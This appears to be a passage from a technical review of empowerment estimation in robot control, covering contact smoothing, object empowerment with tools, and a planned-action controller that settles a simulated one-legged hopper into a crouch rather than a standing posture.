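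Averaging also handles sudden jumps poorly. Suppose a lid springs open by 2 units when the agent pushes further than 1. The slope is zero at every sampled push, so averaging exact derivatives gives zero however many samples the program takes. Suh and colleagues prove that this failure is general and show that finite differences avoid it. For the lid, a least-squares slope gives 1.60 bits, which is too high because a lid with two positions can carry at most 1 bit. An averaged slope can therefore overestimate empowerment as well as underestimate it.

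The method works well in planning. Suh and colleagues tested it on pushing a box across a plane and tipping a box on its edge, both starting out of contact. The planner made no progress with exact gradients but steadily approached the goal with gradients averaged over 100 samples. Exact gradients did reduce the cost in a task where a two-fingered hand started in contact, but switches between contact modes made the planner unstable.

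The derivative can be zero even without a gap. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives the example of a cube resting on the floor. A slight upward force doesn't move the cube, so the gradient is zero, even though a stronger force would lift it. A tangent score would therefore not count an agent's ability to pick the cube up.

Earlier methods mostly smoothed the whole contact model, but *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) smooths by averaging only at stiff contacts, and uses the result to train control policies for fast movements. If empowerment were computed this way, the parts of the channel matrix that don't depend on stiff contacts would stay exact.

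### Softening the contact itself

A simulator can also replace hard contact with a force that begins before the objects touch, which gives the model a non-zero derivative without sampling. For example, the curve $\varepsilon\ln(1+e^{(u-d)/\varepsilon})$ approaches the exact displacement as the softness $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

At a gap of 1, the tangent score of this softened block is 0.02 bits for a softness of 0.25, 0.51 bits for 0.5 and 1.32 bits for 1. The block ranks above the weak grip only if its softness exceeds about 0.46. Suh and colleagues point out that the choice of smoothing function in such methods is arbitrary. Averaging also requires choosing a width, but the power limit suggests a value.

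Only some soft contact models have this effect. The common penalty method models contact as a stiff spring that acts only when two objects overlap. The spring makes the collision gradual, but the force and its derivative are still zero across a gap. Relaxed models of friction, by contrast, can let a sliding robot drag a box slightly before touching it. Suh and colleagues suggest that similar approximations in popular simulators may help planners by accident. They could help a tangent empowerment score in the same way, and the score would then depend on the simulator's settings.

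The robotics papers on saltation matrices and smoothing don't test either method on empowerment, and the 2012 paper suggests separate contact modes without testing them. The scores above were calculated for one-dimensional examples, so they don't show how well any of these methods would guide a robot. The closest evidence is that a fitted channel matrix found the centre of the walled box.

### Empowerment over objects and tools

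Researchers have studied influence over individual objects mainly in grid worlds, where they can calculate it exactly. Rasheed's doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Object Empowerment* (2026), defines object empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's action sequences to the later state of one chosen object. In a deterministic grid, calculating it only requires counting the states the object can end up in, just as calculating ordinary empowerment only requires counting outcomes.

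The simplest experiment has an agent and a movable box on a 10 by 10 grid. With a horizon of one step, object empowerment is 1 bit in the cells next to the box, where the agent can push it or leave it alone, and zero everywhere else. With longer horizons, the region of positive empowerment spreads outwards, because the agent has time to walk to the box and push it. The values near the box also rise, because the agent can push it to more places. If the box is fixed, object empowerment is zero everywhere.

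An exact calculation can therefore also give zero when the agent is away from the box, but only if the horizon is too short for the agent to reach it. In a continuous version of this world, a tangent channel matrix would give zero at every distance and horizon, because standing still would remain the nominal trajectory.

Rasheed also compares two tools. A broom can push an adjacent object, but the agent has to realign the broom for each new direction. A picker attaches to the object, so the agent can carry it. The picker gives higher empowerment over a larger area. A tangent score would also be higher for an attached picker than for a broom not quite touching the object, but this would be true even if the picker could hardly move the object.

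In *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extend the measure to several tools and objects in MiniHack, a grid-based game environment. An agent holding an axe has 1 bit of empowerment over a tree in a neighbouring cell and none over a tree further away. A magic wand works along whole rows and columns, so the agent can influence objects from much further away. For each task, the program selects the tool that gives the agent the highest average empowerment over the relevant objects.

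One of their experiments depends on a chain of contacts. The agent has to push a boulder that is behind a locked door, which it can destroy with an axe. The axe has no direct effect on the boulder, but with a horizon of at least seven steps, the calculated empowerment over the boulder is positive because the agent can break through the door and then push. Each link in the chain is a change of mode, and the agent influences the boulder only if every link succeeds.

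In all three of the paper's experiments, agents rewarded for object empowerment as well as the task learned faster than agents trained with the same standard algorithm on the task reward alone, over ten runs each. High empowerment near a tool or an object drew the agents towards it before they had earned any task reward. This benefit depends on positive empowerment scores at a distance from the object, and a tangent matrix does not provide them.

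The thesis also tests tools that sometimes fail. In a 13 by 13 grid with three pickers, average empowerment over a can falls only from 0.70 bits with a reliable picker to 0.65 bits with one that fails 90% of the time. The drop is small because the average includes many states where the picker is irrelevant. Next to the tool, with a horizon of six steps, empowerment falls from 4.86 bits to 2.40 bits.

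Both works leave continuous control to future research and say that existing Gaussian-channel methods could be used directly for it. The gap example shows that this claim is too optimistic for a tangent channel matrix.

In continuous simulation, the closest test is the ball experiment of Ji and colleagues, where Latent-GCE did worse than their skill-based estimator. One possible reason is that many of the sampled action sequences never touched the ball. A comparison on a single block could test this by varying the gap and the power limit, with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as the reference. It would also avoid the compressed action sequences that complicated their result.

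## The hopping robot: standing or crouching

A hopping robot combines two of the difficulties above, because it has to balance and its foot keeps making and breaking contact with the ground. Researchers have twice tried linear-Gaussian empowerment on a simulated one-legged hopper, and the robot ended up in a different posture each time. Latent-GCE, which fits its channel matrix to data, kept the robot standing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah, Makarenko and Tiomkin, October 2026) describes a controller that got the robot up after a fall, after which the robot settled in a crouch.

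The hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, connected by three motorized joints. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version of a widely used hopper simulation, gives the default settings. The robot starts with a straight leg and its torso at a height of 1.25 m. It counts as fallen if the torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by more than 0.2 radians. Each control step lasts 0.008 seconds.

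Zhao and colleagues used an earlier version of the hopping robot from OpenAI Gym. They chose a horizon of 64 steps, about half a second at the current step length. They expected the robot to stand because a standing robot can move freely to the left and right. The trained policy kept the torso at an average height of about 1 over a 200-step episode, while a robot that moved at random fell over.

If their version used the current defaults, a height of 1 m was 25 cm below the starting height. A robot with a straight leg would have to lean by about 37 degrees to lower its torso that far, and it could not hold that position. The "standing" robot must therefore have bent its joints, unless the average includes a gradual descent. Chung and colleagues do not report the torso height in their crouch, so the two postures may be more alike than one would expect from their names.

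### Linearizing around a plan

The older tangent method linearizes around the motion that follows when the agent does nothing, which is an awkward reference for a hopper. If a crouching robot switches off its motors, its leg folds, and a body in free fall drops 30 cm in a quarter of a second. The method would therefore score the crouch by what small torques can do while the robot collapses.

Chung and colleagues linearize around a planned sequence of actions instead, which can include the torques that hold the robot up. At each time step, their controller does the following:

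1. It takes the current plan $\bar a = (\bar a_0,\dots,\bar a_{n-1})$ and generates many variations of it at random.
2. It simulates each variation from the current state $s_0$ and calculates the Jacobians along the resulting motion. Multiplying them together gives a tangent channel matrix $T(s_0,\bar a)$, which now depends on the plan as well as the starting state.
3. It centres the Gaussian probing distribution on the plan and uses water-filling to find the best covariance $\Sigma_A$ for the deviations from it.
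4. It uses the scores to improve the plan, executes the first action, shifts the remaining actions forward by one step and starts again.

The score of a plan is

$$\mathcal E(s_0,\bar a)=\max_{\Sigma_A}\ \tfrac12\ln\Big|\,T(s_0,\bar a)\,\Sigma_A\,T(s_0,\bar a)^{\mathsf T}+\Sigma_z\,\Big|$$

This differs from the capacity by a constant, because the formula does not subtract the entropy of the noise. The noise covariance $\Sigma_z$ is the same for every plan, so the constant does not affect any comparison.

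Changing the plan would not change the score in a truly linear system, where the channel matrix is the same along every trajectory. In a nonlinear system, the plan can take the robot to states where small changes in torque have larger effects. If the plan is zero at every step, the score reduces to the older one.

This procedure is a form of model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and executes only the start of each plan. The paper tests four ways of improving the plan. Random shooting generates plans independently and keeps the best, while predictive sampling varies the previous plan and keeps the best variation. The cross-entropy method (CEM) moves its sampling distribution towards the highest-scoring plans. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the plans, giving higher-scoring ones more weight.

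### Why the older controller needs second derivatives

The older controller the paper uses for comparison pushes in the direction that increases empowerment fastest. Its action is proportional to $G^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{\!s}\,C(s)$, where $G$ is the Jacobian of the next state with respect to the action and $C(s)$ is the linear-Gaussian capacity.

A system with one state variable and one action shows what this gradient requires. Let the next state be $s + g(s)\,a$, so that the effect of an action depends on where the agent is. With noise variance $\sigma_z^2$, the one-step capacity and its slope are

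$$C(s)=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{g(s)^2P}{\sigma_z^2}\right),\qquad \frac{dC}{ds}=\frac{g(s)\,g'(s)\,P}{\sigma_z^2+g(s)^2P}$$

The capacity depends on $g$, a first derivative of the dynamics. The slope of the capacity also depends on $g'$, a second derivative. A planner that compares the capacities of candidates needs only $g$.

The difference is larger for the hopper, which has six positions, six velocities and three torques, so the Jacobians for one time step have 180 entries. The gradient of empowerment also depends on up to 1,368 distinct second derivatives per step. Where the foot touches the ground, the first derivatives can change abruptly, and the second derivatives can be very large or undefined.

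However, a controller can avoid second derivatives without linearizing around a plan. The greedy controllers of Tiomkin et al. and Salge et al. compare candidate actions, which takes only first derivatives, and choose the one that leads to the highest empowerment.

The new controller differs from the gradient controller in its reference motion, how it chooses actions and how far ahead it plans. A controller that sampled plans in the same way but scored the resulting states with the older zero-action formula would help separate these effects, but the paper does not include one.

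### Is the score still a property of the state?

Empowerment depends only on the state, but $\mathcal E(s_0,\bar a)$ also depends on a plan. Chung and colleagues therefore define a state's empowerment as the largest value of $\mathcal E(s_0,\bar a)$ over all plans. This gives each state a single value, but it can rank states differently from the original definition.

For example, suppose an agent first moves along a line and then pulls a lever. A sensor measures only the lever's effect, with a noise variance of 1. The lever has a gain of 1 where the agent stands and a gain of 4 one unit away. With $P = 1$, linearizing around zero actions gives 0.50 bits at the current position and 2.04 bits at the better one. Linearizing around a plan to move one unit before pulling the lever also gives 2.04 bits at the current position. The two positions tie because the estimate for the current position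 uses the gain at a place the agent has not yet reached.

The agent can achieve the higher score of 2.04 bits by choosing actions from a Gaussian centred on a non-zero plan. But the planned movement has a squared size of 1, and the deviations from the plan use another 1, so the agent needs a power limit of 2 under the original definition. The zero-action formula gives only 0.79 bits at that limit. In general, if the linear model is accurate around the plan, the score computed around the plan is a lower bound on the state's true empowerment at a limit of $P+\lVert\bar a\rVert^2$.

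The power limit in water-filling applies only to deviations from the plan, and the paper states no separate limit for the plan itself. The scores of two states may therefore assume different limits on total power. Holding a crouch takes torque, but a perfectly balanced straight robot needs almost none. If the plan's torques counted towards the limit, the crouch would have less power left for deviations and might no longer score higher than standing.

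The score also depends on how well the planner searches. A state can score low because it offers few options or because the random variations did not include a good plan. So the finding that crouching is "more controllable" than standing straight applies only to the plans the controller found, unless a thorough search from both postures gives the same order.

### Results on the hopper and the pendulums

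In the hopper experiment, Chung and colleagues dropped the robot, and it landed in a position it could not control. The new controller, which had no reward for getting up or balancing, then brought it into a crouch that the paper says it can hold indefinitely. The robot's empowerment score stayed smooth under this controller, but under the gradient controller it fluctuated widely and fell to a low value, and the robot did not recover.

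The paper attributes the older controller's failure to the difficulty of using second derivatives in such a complex system. This is plausible, but a related test shows that second derivatives are not the only problem. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) used a linear-Gaussian controller that executes the action with the highest empowerment. They measured height on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (fully upright), averaged over the last tenth of the run. The controller reached 0.9996 with a pole on a cart, but only 0.54 with a double pendulum, 0.34 with a triple pendulum and 0.40 with a flat humanoid figure attached at the feet. On average, the tip of the double pendulum was just above its pivot.

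The single-pendulum swing-up described earlier was one of three swing-up tests of the new controller. The success rate is again the share of time spent within 0.1 radians of upright after the swing-up. For the double pendulum, both links must be upright at once. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds. "Combined" means the controller also received a reward for each planned time step in the upright range.

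| Planner | Objective | Single pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | Empowerment | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Random shooting | Combined | 95% | 79% | 0% |
| Predictive sampling | Empowerment | 49% | 81% | 0% |
| Predictive sampling | Combined | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| CEM | Empowerment | 59% | 76% | 3% |
| CEM | Combined | 100% | 99% | 46% |
| MPPI | Empowerment | 23% | 24% | 0% |
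| MPPI | Combined | 93% | 60% | 0% |

The reward alone failed on the cart-pole and the double pendulum too. With either random shooting or MPPI, the combination and empowerment alone both score 0% on the double pendulum. The abstract's claim that the combination "matches or exceeds" either objective alone is therefore more accurate than the table caption's claim that it consistently outperforms empowerment alone.

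The combined results are also weaker evidence for empowerment's ranking of states than they look. The controller multiplies empowerment by 0.0001 and adds a reward equal to the number of planned time steps in the upright range. One extra upright step therefore outweighs any difference in empowerment below 10,000 nats, so empowerment acts only as a tie-breaker. It matters while none of the sampled plans reaches the upright range, because the reward is then zero for all of them, but once some plans do, the choice depends mainly on the reward.

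On the double pendulum with predictive sampling, for example, empowerment alone never met the success criterion, but empowerment combined with the reward met it 86% of the time. Empowerment brought the links close enough to upright for the planner to find the reward, but did not keep them there. Empowerment is therefore useful for exploration, even though the upright position may not have had the highest score.

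### The limits the authors report

The controller is very sensitive to the horizon, but Chung and colleagues have no rule for choosing it. They do not test whether the linear model's growing error explains why longer horizons do not steadily help.

The controller also needs many parallel simulations, particularly in complex environments. With a well-designed task reward, the same kind of planner often needs fewer simulations to learn to walk or handle objects. The paper describes the method as efficient and suitable for real-time control, but it gives no computing times. Each candidate plan requires a simulation, Jacobians at every step and a water-filling calculation, so the controller may still be slow even though it avoids second derivatives.

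For more complex robots, the authors call for estimators that do not assume a linear-Gaussian channel, perhaps based on diffusion models, which can represent more varied distributions of actions. They also suggest replacing empowerment with controllable information production, a measure that Shah and Tiomkin developed. It uses the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents to estimate how fast small deviations from a planned motion would grow if the agent did not correct them.

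With a CEM-type planner, that measure raised all four of Shah and Tiomkin's systems to at least 93% of full height. Their empowerment controller had no such planner, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the measure. The new measure needs no noise level or probing distribution, but its formula contains only derivatives with respect to the state, so it does not directly account for whether the motors can control the instability it rewards. Shah and Tiomkin did not test a hopper.

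### Why the postures might differ

The two hopper experiments differ in almost every setting that affects an empowerment score.

| | Latent-GCE | Planned-action controller |
|---|---|---|
| Channel matrix | Fitted to data by neural networks | Exact derivatives |
| Reference motion | Depends on the policy that gathers the data | An optimized plan |
| Horizon | 64 steps | Not reported |
| Noise | Added in learned coordinates | Small, size not reported |
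| Choice of actions | A trained policy | Repeated planning |
| Start of the hopper test | The Gym default is a straight leg | A drop from above the ground |
| Reported torso height | About 1 | Not reported |

A simple model of a leg suggests that a preference for bent joints could be correct. Suppose the thigh and lower leg are each 0.5 m long and tilt from the vertical by the same angle $q$ in opposite directions, so that the hip stays above the foot. The hip is then $\cos q$ metres high. When the leg is straight, a small bend has no first-order effect on this height. When $q$ is 0.6 radians, the hip is 17 cm lower, and a small change in the angle raises or lowers it in proportion.

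If the agent can change the angle by 0.2 radians in root mean square and a sensor measures the height with noise of 1 cm, the formula gives 0 bits for the straight leg and 3.50 bits for the bent one. The true capacity of the straight leg is between 0.9 and 1.9 bits, because a larger bend lowers the hip by a measurable amount. The bent leg's true capacity is at least 3.2 bits. The tangent matrix gives too large a difference between the postures but the correct ranking.

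The difference almost disappears if the agent also senses the angle, with noise of 0.01 radians. The straight leg then scores 4.32 bits and the bent leg 4.52. The hopper's observations include its joint angles as well as its height, so the relative noise levels determine how much the bend matters. Chung and colleagues do not report these levels, and Latent-GCE measures noise in coordinates with no fixed physical scale. Zhao also argues that a standing robot can move left and right, but this may have little effect on the calculation because the standard observations leave out horizontal position.

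A lower body also tips over faster. In the linear model, if all the mass were 0.8 m above the foot instead of 1.25 m, a constant ankle torque would tilt the robot 2.7 times as far in 64 steps and 6.4 times as far in 2 seconds. Longer horizons would therefore favour the crouch, at least until the model became inaccurate. A difference in horizon could partly explain why the results differ, but this can't be checked because the 2026 paper gives no horizon for the hopper.

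The change from zero actions to a plan explains why the new controller can assign value to a crouch that the older one would score as a collapse. It explains less about the contrast with Latent-GCE, which already fits its matrix to the actions of a trained policy. That matrix might still miss part of the crouch's advantage, because its action encoder compresses 192 torque values into 32 numbers and a linear fit to large movements can average out an effect that an exact derivative would capture.

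How the policy was trained may matter more. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward at each step counts half as much as one at the step before. A reward ten steps (0.08 seconds) ahead counts less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Even in free fall, the robot would drop only 3 cm in that time. A policy trained this way could stay near its starting posture even if the learned scores were higher in a deeper crouch. The controller in the other experiment raised the robot from the ground and could have stopped at the first good position on the way up.

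The papers may also have used different robots. The 2026 paper does not specify its hopper model, and models differ. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, for example, has touch sensors at the toe and heel and starts with random joint angles. Different masses, joint limits or motor strengths could change which posture has more empowerment. According to the 2026 paper, its code is public, so readers may be able to find the robot model and the missing settings there.

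The starting position and the short-sighted training seem the simplest explanation, because they don't require the two empowerment landscapes to differ. Neither paper reports scores for both postures, so the experiments do not show that the estimators rank the two postures differently.

### A test that could decide

No one appears to have published an independent estimate of the hopper's true capacity in either posture. A useful estimate would use a single robot model in a series of postures, from a straight leg to a deep crouch, with the same horizon, torque limits and sensor noise in each.

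The sampling method of Jung and colleagues could then give a reference value from the full simulation, including contacts. With three torque levels at each of the three joints and one change halfway through the horizon, there are 729 action sequences. With 200 noise samples per sequence, one round requires computing about 106 million terms per posture, which is feasible offline.

A finite list of torques gives only a lower bound, so researchers would need to check that the order of the postures stays the same with a larger set of sequences, such as the 19,683 that result from allowing two changes of torque. They should also repeat the calculation at several noise levels, since there may be no single correct order.

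They could calculate the zero-action score, the best score around a plan and the score from a fitted matrix at the same postures. All the linear calculations should use the same total power, including the plan's torques, and this power should match the mean square that the reference method uses. If only the zero-action score favoured the straight leg, the cause would be the reference motion. If the fitted and tangent matrices disagreed around the same plan, the cause would be how each approximates the dynamics.

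A quicker experiment would be to swap the starting positions, with the planned-action controller starting on a straight leg and the Latent-GCE policy in the crouch, and record the torso height over several seconds. If each robot kept its starting posture, both postures would probably be local peaks of empowerment, and the original results would be little evidence of which one has more.
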